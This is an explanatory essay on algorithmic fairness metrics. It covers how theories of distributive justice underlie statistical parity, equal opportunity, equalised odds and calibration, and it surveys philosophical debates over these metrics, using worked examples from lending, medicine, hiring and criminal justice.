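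Philosophers disagree about what can justify such a claim. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern et al., 2021) reviews the main answers. On desert-based theories, people may earn a larger share through contribution, effort or sacrifice. Critics reply that contribution depends partly on talent, which is a matter of luck, and that people can deserve things they did nothing to earn, such as compensation for a faulty product. Luck egalitarians would correct inequalities that come from brute luck, such as the family one is born into, but not those that come from option luck, the result of a gamble one could have declined. This can be harsh, since someone ruined by her own bad choice may still have a right to help.

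### Patterns of justice

The last component is the pattern of justice, the rule that a just distribution must follow. This rule need not require people with equal claims to end up equally well off. Baumann and colleagues formalise four patterns for two groups, writing E(U) for average expected utility, A for the group and J for the claim differentiator.

- Equality: E(U | J = j, A = 0) = E(U | J = j, A = 1). The groups must have the same average utility.
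- Maximin: choose the decision rule with the highest E(U) for the worst-off group. This is the pattern John Rawls defended.
- Priority: choose the decision rule with the highest k × E(U) of the worst-off group + E(U) of the better-off group, where k is greater than 1.
- Sufficiency: E(U | J = j, A = a) ≥ t for every group a. Every group must reach a minimum, t.

The patterns can favour different decisions. Suppose a bank is considering three lending rules.

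| Lending rule | Average utility, first group | Average utility, second group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Equality selects rule A, and maximin selects B. Priority selects C if k is 2 (a total of 0.96, against 0.80 for B) but B if k is 5 (1.55, against 1.50 for C). Under sufficiency, all three rules are acceptable if the minimum is 0.15, but only B is if the minimum is 0.22. So a bank that adopts priority or sufficiency still has to choose k or the minimum, and that choice can determine which rule it uses.

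Rule A illustrates the best-known objection to equality, called levelling down, because both groups would be better off under B. But egalitarians have a serious argument. As Kuppler and colleagues present it, people of equal moral worth must be able to justify a distribution to one another, and anyone who wants a larger share must give a reason the others can accept. Without such a reason, only equal shares are legitimate.

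Sufficiency and priority have their own difficulties. Under sufficiency, the smallest gain to someone below the minimum outweighs any gain to someone above it, and inequality above the minimum doesn't count. Under priority, many small gains to comfortable people can outweigh a large gain to one person in serious need. Under either pattern, people's responsibility for their situation matters only if the claim differentiator takes it into account.

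### The values behind familiar metrics

The usual fairness metrics are special cases of this framework. They all use equality as the pattern and assume that each outcome is worth the same to members of every group, but they differ in the other choices.

| Metric | What makes a difference to a person's utility | Who is compared |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Only the decision: w11 = w10 and w01 = w00, but the two values differ | Everyone |
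| Equal opportunity | The decision, for people who have the property: w11 ≠ w01 | Only people who truly have the property |
| Equalised odds | The decision, for both kinds of people: w11 ≠ w01 and w10 ≠ w00 | People with the same true outcome, for both outcomes |
| Predictive parity | The true outcome, for people with a positive decision: w11 ≠ w10 | Only people who got a positive decision |

The proof for equal opportunity takes two lines. For someone who has the property, y is 1, so her utility is w01 + (w11 − w01) × d. Averaging over such people in a group replaces d with the group's true positive rate (TPR):

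average utility = w01 + (w11 − w01) × TPR

The weights are the same for both groups, so the average utilities are equal exactly when the true positive rates (TPRs) are equal. The formula also helps in deciding how large a TPR gap to tolerate, because the gap in utility is the TPR gap multiplied by the difference between w11 and w01. A gap of five percentage points in access to a transplant is therefore a much larger inequality than the same gap in access to a store card.

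Baumann and colleagues spell out what a bank assumes if it adopts equal opportunity for men and women as its fairness metric. First, it assumes that only applicants who would repay have a legitimate claim to a loan, so what happens to defaulters is irrelevant to fairness. Second, it assumes that a loan benefits all of these applicants equally. Third, it assumes that fairness consists in approving the same share of men and women among them, even if reaching equality leaves both sexes worse off. A bank that approves 80% of the men who would repay and 70% of the women could comply by turning away more men.

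Each assumption is open to challenge, and the one about defaulters is particularly doubtful. Defaulting harms borrowers so badly that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, applying Rawls to lending, derive equal false positive rates, a metric that concerns only the applicants whom equal opportunity leaves out. Their derivation also has a gap, because Rawls's principle concerns how well off the worst-off group is, and equal false positive rates guarantee nothing about that. They accept this, and treat equal rates as a stand-in that simulations support. If the stand-in fails, they would have the bank maximise the worst-off group's financial position directly. In the four-part framework, that is maximin with a large negative weight on default, which matches none of the metrics in the table.

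Predictive parity rests on an odder assumption, because people's claims depend on the decision the system itself has made. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, try to make sense of this. They start from equality of opportunity, the view that people's prospects may depend on factors they are accountable for but not on circumstances such as race or family background. Decisions give people more or less than they deserve, and Heidari and colleagues call the difference a person's advantage. Equality of opportunity then requires that people who are alike in what they are accountable for have the same chances of getting more or less than they deserve.

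On this account, statistical parity fits if everyone deserves the same, equalised odds if people deserve what matches their true outcome, and predictive parity if they deserve what matches the prediction. Heidari and colleagues illustrate the last case with drink-driving laws, which punish drivers for the risk they create, whether or not they cause an accident, because whether they do is largely luck. They also imagine an online course that predicts from students' study habits whether they will pass a difficult oral exam, which students who fail must wait a year to retake. The students are responsible for how they have studied, so those with the same prediction deserve the same, and a prediction of "pass" should be equally reliable for every ethnic group.

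Predictive parity also requires a different version of equality of opportunity, based on people's rank within their own group. Suppose two women, Alice and Anna, apply for a job with five and three years of education, and two men, Ben and Bob, apply with seven and five. On a Rawlsian view that counts education as the relevant effort, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects. On the luck egalitarian view, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each is the more educated applicant of their sex.

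Heidari and colleagues can use this to interpret the impossibility proofs. On their reading, equalised odds and predictive parity conflict because they rest on different views of what people are accountable for, and in most settings at most one of those views is acceptable. A designer who has settled the moral question therefore has no reason to want both. In the COMPAS dispute, she would have to decide whether defendants have equal claims because they would behave alike or because their scores are alike. But someone who thinks both matter, which is not an unusual view, still faces the conflict.

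### The cancer drug

Baumann and colleagues test their framework on an invented hospital with a new cancer drug. The drug cures everyone who takes it, but some patients suffer side effects that need further treatment and severely reduce their quality of life for a year. Because the drug and the further treatment are both expensive, the hospital gives the drug only to patients with a better than 50% chance of avoiding side effects. The clinical trials did not recruit a representative sample, so minority patients are less likely to avoid side effects, and fewer of them get the drug.

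Someone choosing among the standard metrics might well pick statistical parity. A patient's risk of side effects doesn't make her less deserving of a cure, so everyone has an equal claim, and the hospital should treat the same share of each group.

The four-part framework also includes the treatment's effect on the patient. Baumann and colleagues measure this in disability-adjusted life years, where −1 is the loss of one year of full health. A patient who takes the drug without side effects scores 0, an untreated patient −0.4, and a patient who takes it and has side effects −0.8. If a patient's chance of avoiding side effects is p, her expected utility is −0.8 × (1 − p) with the drug and −0.4 without it. She should therefore take the drug if p is 60%, which gives −0.32, but not if p is 40%, which gives −0.48.

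To equalise treatment rates, the hospital has to give the drug to minority patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is below 50%, withhold it from majority patients whose chance is above 50%, or both. Suppose each group has 100 patients, and every patient has either an 80% or a 40% chance of avoiding side effects. The chance is 80% for 60 patients in the majority and 30 in the minority.

| Policy | Minority treated | Minority average | Majority treated | Majority average |
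|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients above 50% | 30% | −0.328 | 60% | −0.256 |
| Treat the same share of each group | 45% | −0.340 | 45% | −0.292 |

Equal treatment rates make both groups worse off but narrow the gap between their averages from 0.072 to 0.048, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would record an improvement. Baumann and colleagues instead suggest maximin as a reasonable pattern for medicine, where caution about bad outcomes is appropriate. With these numbers, maximin favours the hospital's original policy.

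This result depends heavily on how bad the side effects are. If they scored −0.5 instead of −0.8, a patient with a 40% chance of avoiding them would have an expected score of −0.30 with the drug and −0.40 without it. The extra minority patients would gain from treatment, and the hospital would be denying them that benefit to save money. No rule for allocating the drug deals with the unrepresentative trials either. The example does show that equal treatment rates can harm the group they are supposed to protect, and that nobody can tell whether they do without putting a value on the outcomes.

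Heidari and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation. They trained models on data from 1,994 US communities to predict violent crime rates, and assigned each community a utility based on its actual and predicted crime. One method quickly closed the gaps in prediction errors between majority-white communities and the rest, but it left the disadvantaged group with much lower utility than a method that maximised the worse-off group's utility. They made up the utility functions for illustration, so the simulation does not show how often this happens.

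### Separating prediction from allocation

Kuppler and colleagues think that much of this literature applies ideas of justice to the wrong part of an automated system. Such a system predicts something about each person, and then an allocation rule turns the predictions into decisions about who gets what. In their view, justice depends almost entirely on the allocation rule, and the predictions need only be as accurate as possible for everyone.

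They illustrate this with an employment agency that has limited training places and predicts which jobseekers will still be out of work in six months. The agency would allocate the places differently depending on which theory of justice it followed.

| Theory | How to allocate the training places |
|---|---|
| Equality | So that all jobseekers are eventually served equally |
| Desert | To people who have contributed most to public welfare, or to members of historically marginalised groups |
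| Sufficiency | To people whose resources fall below a set minimum |
| Priority | To people in the greatest hardship first |
| Equality of opportunity | So that everyone who is equally eligible has the same real chance of a place |

Suppose discrimination by employers makes it harder for women to find work, so that 60 of 100 women but only 40 of 100 men would still be unemployed after six months. An agency with 100 places and accurate predictions could give one to each of these 100 people. If statistical parity required it to predict unemployment for 50 women and 50 men, at least ten women who needed a place would go without, and at least ten men who would have found work anyway would get one. The equal predictions would hide the disadvantage that gives the women a stronger claim to a place.

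Kuppler and colleagues conclude that the link between fairness metrics and theories of justice is weak. They find that statistical parity expresses a luck egalitarian idea, which applies only where personal responsibility matters. Metrics such as equal opportunity take a principle about access to desirable positions and apply it to the distribution of prediction errors, which is a different matter. People may deserve or need different amounts of help, but Kuppler and colleagues see no reason why anyone should deserve a higher chance of a mistaken prediction. They therefore prefer metrics such as equal accuracy, which compares the overall share of correct predictions in each group, and they would extend the comparison beyond the usual protected groups.

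Heidari and colleagues regard equal accuracy as fundamentally flawed because it treats errors that help people the same as errors that harm them. A lender could be wrong about 10% of each group and satisfy equal accuracy, even if every error in one group was a wrongful refusal and every error in the other was an undeserved approval. The objection seems strong wherever a prediction leads directly to a decision, as it does at the invented bank.

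The separation also works best when predictions are nearly perfect. In practice they are not, and when base rates differ between groups, deciding which group bears more of which kind of mistake is itself a question about allocating burdens. Kuppler and colleagues rely on a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker" to correct the injustices that accurate predictions reveal. An agency that wanted to save money could use the same predictions to drop the jobseekers who are hardest to place.

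### Beliefs about the data

Accurate prediction also requires accurate records. In the employment example, it is fairly safe to assume the records are accurate, since an agency can find out whether someone has a job. In other settings, the records may mislead in ways that differ between groups, so two people with the same values can derive different metrics.

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision should rest on from the available measurements of them. A college might want to admit students with perseverance, but it can only observe their answers to a questionnaire. It might want intelligence but observe a test score. Nobody can check directly how well the measurements match the qualities, so the college has to make an assumption about how well they match.

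Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are essentially correct. A college that believes this can try to be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly, but it cannot fully succeed with a yes-or-no decision, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have essentially the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so any large gap between their records comes from the measurement. A college that believes this should give the groups similar outcomes, as statistical parity requires. Friedler and colleagues prove that such a policy avoids discrimination between the groups if the belief is true, but if it is false, the policy can discriminate against the group that is better prepared.

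*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the distinction to reoffending. Suppose that 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 75% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. A model trained on those records will give the first group higher risk scores, and an auditor who uses the same records may find the scores perfectly calibrated. Someone who believed that the groups reoffend at the same rate would reject the scores, and in this example would be right. Because the true base rates are equal, the proofs that fairness metrics conflict apply only to the arrest records, not to people's actual conduct.

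According to *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), someone who assumes that the data contain no structural discrimination can reasonably choose equal calibration, which permits different outcomes for groups with different base rates. So people who agree about what defendants are owed may still disagree about whether to use calibration or statistical parity, because they disagree about whether the police discriminate.

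Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading of "we're all equal". An admissions officer may accept that the groups differ in preparation, attribute the difference to neighbourhood schools that the applicants did not choose, and decide to treat the groups as equal anyway. The mathematics is the same on both readings. Surveys of crime victims or better tests might change the mind of someone who holds the factual version, but they have no bearing on the moral one. Intermediate positions are also possible, since biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference.

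### Rival answers at each step

Once an analyst has fixed the weights, the groups, the claims, the pattern and a belief about the data, the metric follows, in simple cases by algebra. But informed people disagree about each of these choices.

*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) applies to fairness metrics a long-running philosophical dispute that bears on the choice of weights. Rawls measured how well off people are by their resources, in which he included rights and opportunities as well as money. Amartya Sen and other capability theorists object that people differ in what they can do with the same resources, so measuring resources disadvantages disabled people in particular. Suppose a business loan is worth 1 to most borrowers who would repay it but 0.8 to a wheelchair user, who must spend part of it adapting the premises. If the bank approves 80% of good borrowers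 in both groups, it satisfies equal opportunity, but the average utilities are 0.80 and 0.64. To equalise them, it would have to approve every wheelchair user who would repay. The four-part framework can accommodate weights that differ by group, but it then no longer corresponds neatly to the standard metrics.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe work by Baumann and Loi, who distinguish two kinds of solidarity among insurance policyholders. Under risk solidarity, everyone shares all the risks, which supports equal premiums, as in health schemes that charge everyone the same premium whatever their health. Under chance solidarity, people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck, as in most car insurance. This supports a form of predictive parity, in which people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims whichever group they belong to. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp note that the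 least advantaged may well do better if others subsidise their risks more than chance solidarity allows, so an insurer who follows Rawls could choose a different metric from one who follows chance solidarity.

A single theory can give different answers in different settings. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that missed cases may be the most harmful error in medical diagnosis, unlike in lending. In hiring, Rawls's requirement of fair equality of opportunity takes precedence over helping the worst-off. They take this requirement to mean that a causal metric is needed, because a candidate's social background should not affect her chances. They also acknowledge that the original derivation for loans offered no defence of Rawls's theory beyond its influence.

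Baumann and colleagues note that some theories do not fit the framework, such as Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, which holds that a distribution is just if people acquired what they have by just means, whatever pattern results. They also concede that utilities are hard to define in practice, and they offer no general method for measuring them. The numbers in the drug example are assumptions. A real hospital would have to estimate them, and its patients might disagree about how a year of side effects compares with a year of untreated cancer.

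This research has continued, but it hasn't replaced simpler practices. Baumann (2025) includes the framework in a doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, and stresses that the right metric depends on the ethics of each domain and the harms that different stakeholders might suffer. Baumann also identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off. A year later, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still describes standard practice as picking a metric, computing a single value on test data and comparing it with a fixed threshold. It focuses on better statistical tests and on how people are connected in networks and rankings, and much less on deriving metrics from theories of justice.

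Its warning about small groups also applies to derived metrics. If a repaid loan is worth 1 and a default −4, one default instead of a repayment lowers the average of a group of 20 borrowers by 0.25. Even an analyst with sound moral reasons for comparing those averages could mistake one person's bad luck for an injustice.

The researchers who developed these derivations do not present them as a substitute for consultation. Baumann and colleagues say a merit of their framework is that it "forces stakeholders to make their moral assumptions explicit". Kuppler and colleagues doubt that political philosophers will ever agree on one theory, and want an open debate with everyone involved about which allocation rule suits a given application. Heidari and colleagues let stakeholders and experts decide what people are accountable for, and expect them to rarely agree on the most suitable metric. They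 add that some metrics are still less acceptable than others in a given setting. For instance, an agency that wants to train the jobseekers most likely to stay unemployed has no good reason to insist on predicting unemployment at the same rate for women and men when it knows that their risks differ.

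## Philosophical arguments for and against particular metrics

When two fairness metrics conflict, a designer does not have to choose between them if one is not a requirement of fairness. A philosopher can show that a metric is not required by describing a system that is plainly fair but fails it. One such case is enough, because a fair system must meet every requirement of fairness. If such cases ruled out every metric but one, argument alone would settle what to measure.

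*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) is the best-known philosophical attempt to assess particular metrics. It tests eleven of them against a single thought experiment, and only calibration within groups passes.

### People, coins and rooms

Everyone in an imaginary population has a coin. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People are assigned their coins and one of two rooms, A or B, at random. An algorithm gives each person the number on their coin's label as a score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

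Hedden considers this algorithm perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms and uses the one feature that matters, and no other method could be expected to predict better. He is concerned with unfairness to an individual because of her group, and nobody here gets a different prediction because of her room.

Suppose each room has 20 people. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

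| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Share predicted to get heads (statistical parity) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct (predictive parity) | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
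| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms, since 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and likewise for the other scores. But the algorithm fails every metric in the table, along with two others that compare ratios. The impossibility proofs don't explain these failures, because they concern unequal base rates. The gaps arise because the coins in room A are strongly biased and easy to predict, while those in room B all have a chance of heads close to 0.5. Ignoring the labels and giving everyone a score of 0.5 would close the gaps and preserve calibration, but the scores would carry no information about anyone.

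Someone might object that a prediction with no consequences cannot be unfair. Hedden replies that even if the example included prizes that depended on the predictions, the algorithm would still not treat anyone differently because of her room.

He concludes that calibration within groups may be necessary for fairness and that the other ten metrics are not. The coin case only rules out the other metrics and doesn't support calibration, but he also gives a reason in its favour. If a score of 0.7 corresponded to different probabilities in two groups, using the score would seem to mean treating people differently because of their group. He doubts that calibration is sufficient, because fairness may also restrict what information an algorithm uses.

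On this view, when a fair algorithm leads to unjust results, the best remedy may be to change something other than the algorithm. Hedden compares this to a congestion charge, which takes a larger share of income from poor drivers than from rich ones. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Likewise, a court could keep its predictions and change what it does with them. He concedes that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm.

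### People are not coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's logic but doubt that it applies to the systems people worry about. As Hertweck (2023) explains in a summary of the paper, a coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin many times. Nobody can release a defendant repeatedly to measure how often she reoffends, so a risk tool relies on what other people with similar records did. Judging someone by other people's conduct needs a justification, such as preventing a greater harm. Even when there is one, the predictions have to be fair, which might require the metrics that Hedden rejects.

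Hedden partly answers this by also describing a version with no coins, in which a calibrated algorithm predicts something like loan default and borrowers are randomly assigned to rooms. The algorithm could have learned from thousands of other borrowers. Its error rates might still differ between the rooms, and no borrower would have a complaint about her room.

This version avoids the objection about data, but it still relies on the rooms being arbitrary. If thousands of borrowers were assigned to the two rooms at random, the rooms would have nearly the same mix of easy and hard cases, and their error rates would hardly differ. But race and sex affect what happens to people and what appears in their records. Hedden acknowledges this, and he grants that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk. A large gap in error rates between such groups therefore needs an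 explanation. He accepts that a gap can be evidence of unfairness and denies only that the gap is itself unfair. His argument seems to establish that much, but it doesn't justify ignoring the gap in an audit.

The reply doesn't justify the error-rate metrics either. Hertweck says only that they could still be necessary in some settings, without specifying which.

### What a calibrated score means

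Much of calibration's appeal comes from the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing whoever gets it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this idea is mistaken, because everyone belongs to many groups at once and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives the same risk score, 8, to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows the share of each group that has the predicted outcome.

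| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women, and 70% of white 20-year-old women. The calibration figures don't show which of these percentages is Emily's own probability. This is the reference class problem, which philosophers of probability have debated since the nineteenth century.

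Checking calibration for more groups makes the scores more accurate but doesn't solve the problem of finding the right reference class for each person. Any algorithm that makes mistakes is miscalibrated for some group, even if that group is just the people it got wrong. Someone who knew the right reference class for each person could look up that person's probability directly and wouldn't need calibration.

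A defender of calibration might fall back on the claim that women's scores mean the same as men's on average. Hu thinks this would be little comfort to the person with the score. Hedden tries to take a middle position, on which an individual can be treated unfairly because of her group. But a judge who acts only on Emily's score is not obviously treating her as a woman rather than as a 20-year-old.

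Hu argues against the usual reason for valuing calibration but allows that there may be another. The argument doesn't favour other group metrics, which face the same difficulty when people use them to judge how an individual fared. But it makes Hedden's position harder to state. If fairness required calibration for every group, only a perfect predictor would be fair, but anyone who requires it only for some groups has to say which ones and why.

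Benjamin Eva, a philosopher whose work Hu discusses, would protect only groups that matter for social, political or historical reasons. But he also thinks an insurer's algorithm can be fair to older drivers as a group if it treats older drivers with good credit worse than comparable younger drivers and older drivers with bad credit better. An older driver with good credit might still consider this unfair.

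### Hiring without calibration

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues against calibration with the example of an ordinary hiring committee. Five hundred men and 500 women apply for a position. Because past discrimination kept women from getting the relevant experience, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. The committee ignores sex and correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones.

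| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those judged qualified who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

Suppose an employer's error rates are equal for men and women, but a favourable verdict is three times as likely to be correct for a man as for a woman. Lippert-Rasmussen expects many people to see no unfair bias here. A common test for bias, in which researchers send employers identical applications under men's and women's names, would find none either. But anyone who accepts this and thinks that fairness requires calibration in criminal sentencing has to explain why it doesn't in hiring.

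He considers and rejects several explanations. One is that software assesses defendants while people assess applicants. But if software and a committee reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be odd for only those the software rejected to have a complaint. Another is that punishment harms people while a job benefits them, but one can equally describe a short sentence as a benefit. He is confident that the same standard should apply in both settings but less sure what it should be. He leans towards the view that a lack of calibration is not unfair if it merely reflects different base rates.

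Lippert-Rasmussen also adapts an argument against equal error rates into one against calibration. The philosopher Robert Long argued that a black defendant whom COMPAS wrongly rated high-risk cannot complain about the gap in false positive rates, because a white defendant with the same record would have had the same rating. By the same reasoning, an unqualified man cannot complain that the committee's verdicts are uncalibrated, because an unqualified woman would have had the same 10% chance of passing. If both arguments work, fairness requires neither equal error rates nor calibration.

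Hedden could accept much of this. The committee gives a yes or no, so the metric it fails is predictive parity, which the coin case had already ruled out. The disagreement is sharper if the committee gives scores. To calibrate them, it would have to give about 0.84 to a man it judged favourably and 0.27 to a woman it judged favourably, even if their applications were identical. Hedden discusses a similar conflict, in which scores can be calibrated only by taking account of the room a person is in, and he is inclined to allow this. In hiring, that would mean marking women down for being women, which tests with identical applications are meant to detect.

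### Film recommendations and parole

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that fairness requires calibration in some uses but not in others. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination. On their definition, a practice generally discriminates only if it makes a socially significant group worse off, so they ask who is made worse off when scores are uncalibrated.

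Ann and Bob use a film recommender whose scores are supposed to show how likely they are to enjoy each film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the chance of enjoying a film is p, watching it is worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch if p is above 0.5. If the scores are calibrated for women but not for men, Bob will watch some films he should have skipped and skip some he should have watched.

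Equal error rates would not protect men from being served worse than women. Suppose a film recommendation system makes equally many bad recommendations to men and women, but the men have a 10% chance of enjoying those films and the women a 40% chance. If a film adds 1 to a viewer's welfare when enjoyed and subtracts 1 when not, each bad recommendation lowers a man's welfare by 0.8 on average and a woman's by 0.2.

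In the parole case, however, the judge does not discriminate on this definition if, as Loi and Heitz assume, the only relevant harm is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended, and this harm is equally bad for everyone. The judge uses high-risk and low-risk labels that are not equally reliable for men and women, because the two groups' base rates of reoffending differ. But the labels have equal error rates for both, so men and women who would not reoffend suffer the same harm on average.

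The two cases differ because film viewers act on the scores, so misleading scores hurt them directly, while prisoners are affected by the judge's decisions. But whether the judge is fair depends on which harms count, as Loi and Heitz recognise. If time in prison also counted as a harm to people who would have reoffended, the averages for men and women could differ. As in the four-part framework, someone has to put a value on the outcomes before the metric can be derived.

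### Keeping equalised odds and weakening calibration

Equalised odds, which requires true and false positive rates to be equal across groups, also has defenders. They favour it because people who behave alike face the same risk of each kind of mistake, whatever their group. Some philosophers therefore keep equalised odds and look for a weaker version of calibration that is compatible with it. Stewart and colleagues proved that Eva's base rate tracking is still too strong to be compatible.

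A weaker condition called spanning avoids the conflict. It requires only that a group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. This rules out, for instance, a tool that scores everyone's risk at 30% or higher in a group where 25% reoffend.

Suppose that a city's fraud software gives a score of 0.9 to 80% of the fraudsters and 10% of the innocent people in each of two groups, and 0.1 to everyone else. Each group has 1,000 people, with 500 fraudsters in group A and 200 in group B. Both base rates lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the error rates are equal, so the software satisfies both conditions. But among people who score 0.9, 400 of 450 in group A are fraudsters (89%), compared with 160 of 240 in group B (67%). A caseworker who took that score at face value would badly overestimate the probability that a person in group B who received it had committed fraud.

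Spanning is also easy to satisfy, since giving one person in each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1 is enough. It makes sense only as one requirement among several. The proposal shows that giving up enough of calibration removes the conflict, but anyone who valued calibration for making scores equally reliable loses that benefit.

### Different ideas of fairness

Some of these disagreements may be less deep than they look. Hu points out that the participants use "fairness" to mean different things but reply to one another as if they meant the same thing. Hedden is concerned with unfairness to individuals because of their group, Eva with fairness to groups, Long with fair procedures, and Loi and Heitz with discrimination. An algorithm could be fair to individuals in Hedden's sense even if its use left a whole group worse off, so both sides could be right. A bank using the algorithm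 would still have to decide which kind of fairness it owed its applicants.

Philosophers have not agreed on one fairness metric, but their arguments have narrowed what each metric can be said to prove. Unequal error rates don't by themselves prove that a system is unfair, and calibration for a few chosen groups doesn't prove that a score is right for the person who gets it.

This disagreement doesn't show that fairness is "fluid", as the World Economic Forum's article put it. Doctors disagreed for decades about what causes stomach ulcers, though there was an answer all along. Moral questions may be different, but disagreement alone doesn't show that they are. Nor does it show that there is a single answer to find. Fairness may require different things in lending and in parole, as Loi and Heitz suggest, or several metrics may be equally defensible in the same setting.

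### Looking beyond the algorithm

Other critics think the search for the right metric is itself the problem. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) that most research examines one decision procedure in isolation, an approach he calls formal algorithmic fairness. Under this approach, the conflict between metrics looks inescapable, and a tool can appear fair while worsening existing oppression. He proposes substantive algorithmic fairness, which starts from the social conditions that make groups differ and the reasons so much depends on the decision.

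In pretrial detention, for example, reformers could address the disadvantages behind different arrest rates, and courts could detain fewer people, before anyone asked whether an algorithm would help. Fairness metrics would still conflict in any court that used risk scores, but the choice between them would matter less if fewer people went to jail because of their scores.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that fairness is a property of a whole system of decision-making, including the institution, its staff and the people it decides about. In his view, an algorithm's statistics reveal little about whether that system is fair.

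One of his examples is Kentucky, where introducing a risk assessment tool benefited white defendants more than black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, not because the tool was more biased than the judges. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. No metric computed from the scores alone would have revealed this pattern.

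Narayanan also thinks comparisons between groups distract from other objections. If COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still ask whether a state may lock someone up for a crime she hasn't committed. He cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Their answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If that is right, it hardly matters whether the tool satisfies calibration or equalised odds. Similarly, a tool for assessing video interviews gave a candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could treat every group equally and still be useless for choosing whom to hire.

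Some of Narayanan's criticism applies to any attempt to derive a metric from an account of values. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover how much they care about speed or accuracy by choosing between actual policies that offer different amounts of each, and cannot rank their values in the abstract before looking for the best policy. Developers must specify an algorithm's goals in advance, so Narayanan suggests that institutions deliberate about values while they build and test a model, when they can see what each choice would do.

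Narayanan would let democratic politics decide how far an institution should correct past injustice. In 2016, for example, Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it chose for cost and efficiency, and journalists found that a black resident's chance of living in one of them was less than half a white resident's. Philosophers can produce a metric to support almost any view of what Amazon should have done, but Narayanan thinks no such metric will last if the public rejects it.

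"Category error" may be too strong a term here, because Narayanan doesn't want to discard metrics. He would use them as diagnostics that can alert people to a problem in the wider system, not as targets. He also mentions cases in which attention to disparities did some good, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a CV-screening tool that was biased against women. Critics of metrics and the philosophers who argue over them largely agree that a failed metric can be a sign of unfairness. Hedden and Lippert-Rasmussen both allow this, and Fleisher titled a paper on the subject *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*.

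An institution that uses metrics as diagnostics still has to decide which ones to compute and how large a gap should prompt an investigation. Leaving those decisions to politics is a problem because a majority can support an unfair rule. Public support shows that a rule can last, but whether that support can also make the rule fair may depend on how the public decided.

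## Arguments that a fair procedure must decide

Philosophers can go on debating calibration for decades, but a city that starts checking welfare claims next month needs a metric now. Some people therefore set aside the question of which metric is right and ask what would entitle the city to impose one on residents who reject it. Their answer is a fair procedure, and the argument for it has four steps:

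1. Reasonable people disagree about the values behind fairness metrics, and neither argument nor evidence will settle the matter before someone has to decide.
2. When base rates differ, any choice of metric puts a burden on somebody, including people who reject the values behind it.
3. Whoever imposes a burden on people owes them a justification they can accept. Values they reject cannot provide one, but a fair way of deciding can.
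4. A metric should therefore come from a procedure that the people affected have reason to accept, which means one that gives them a say.

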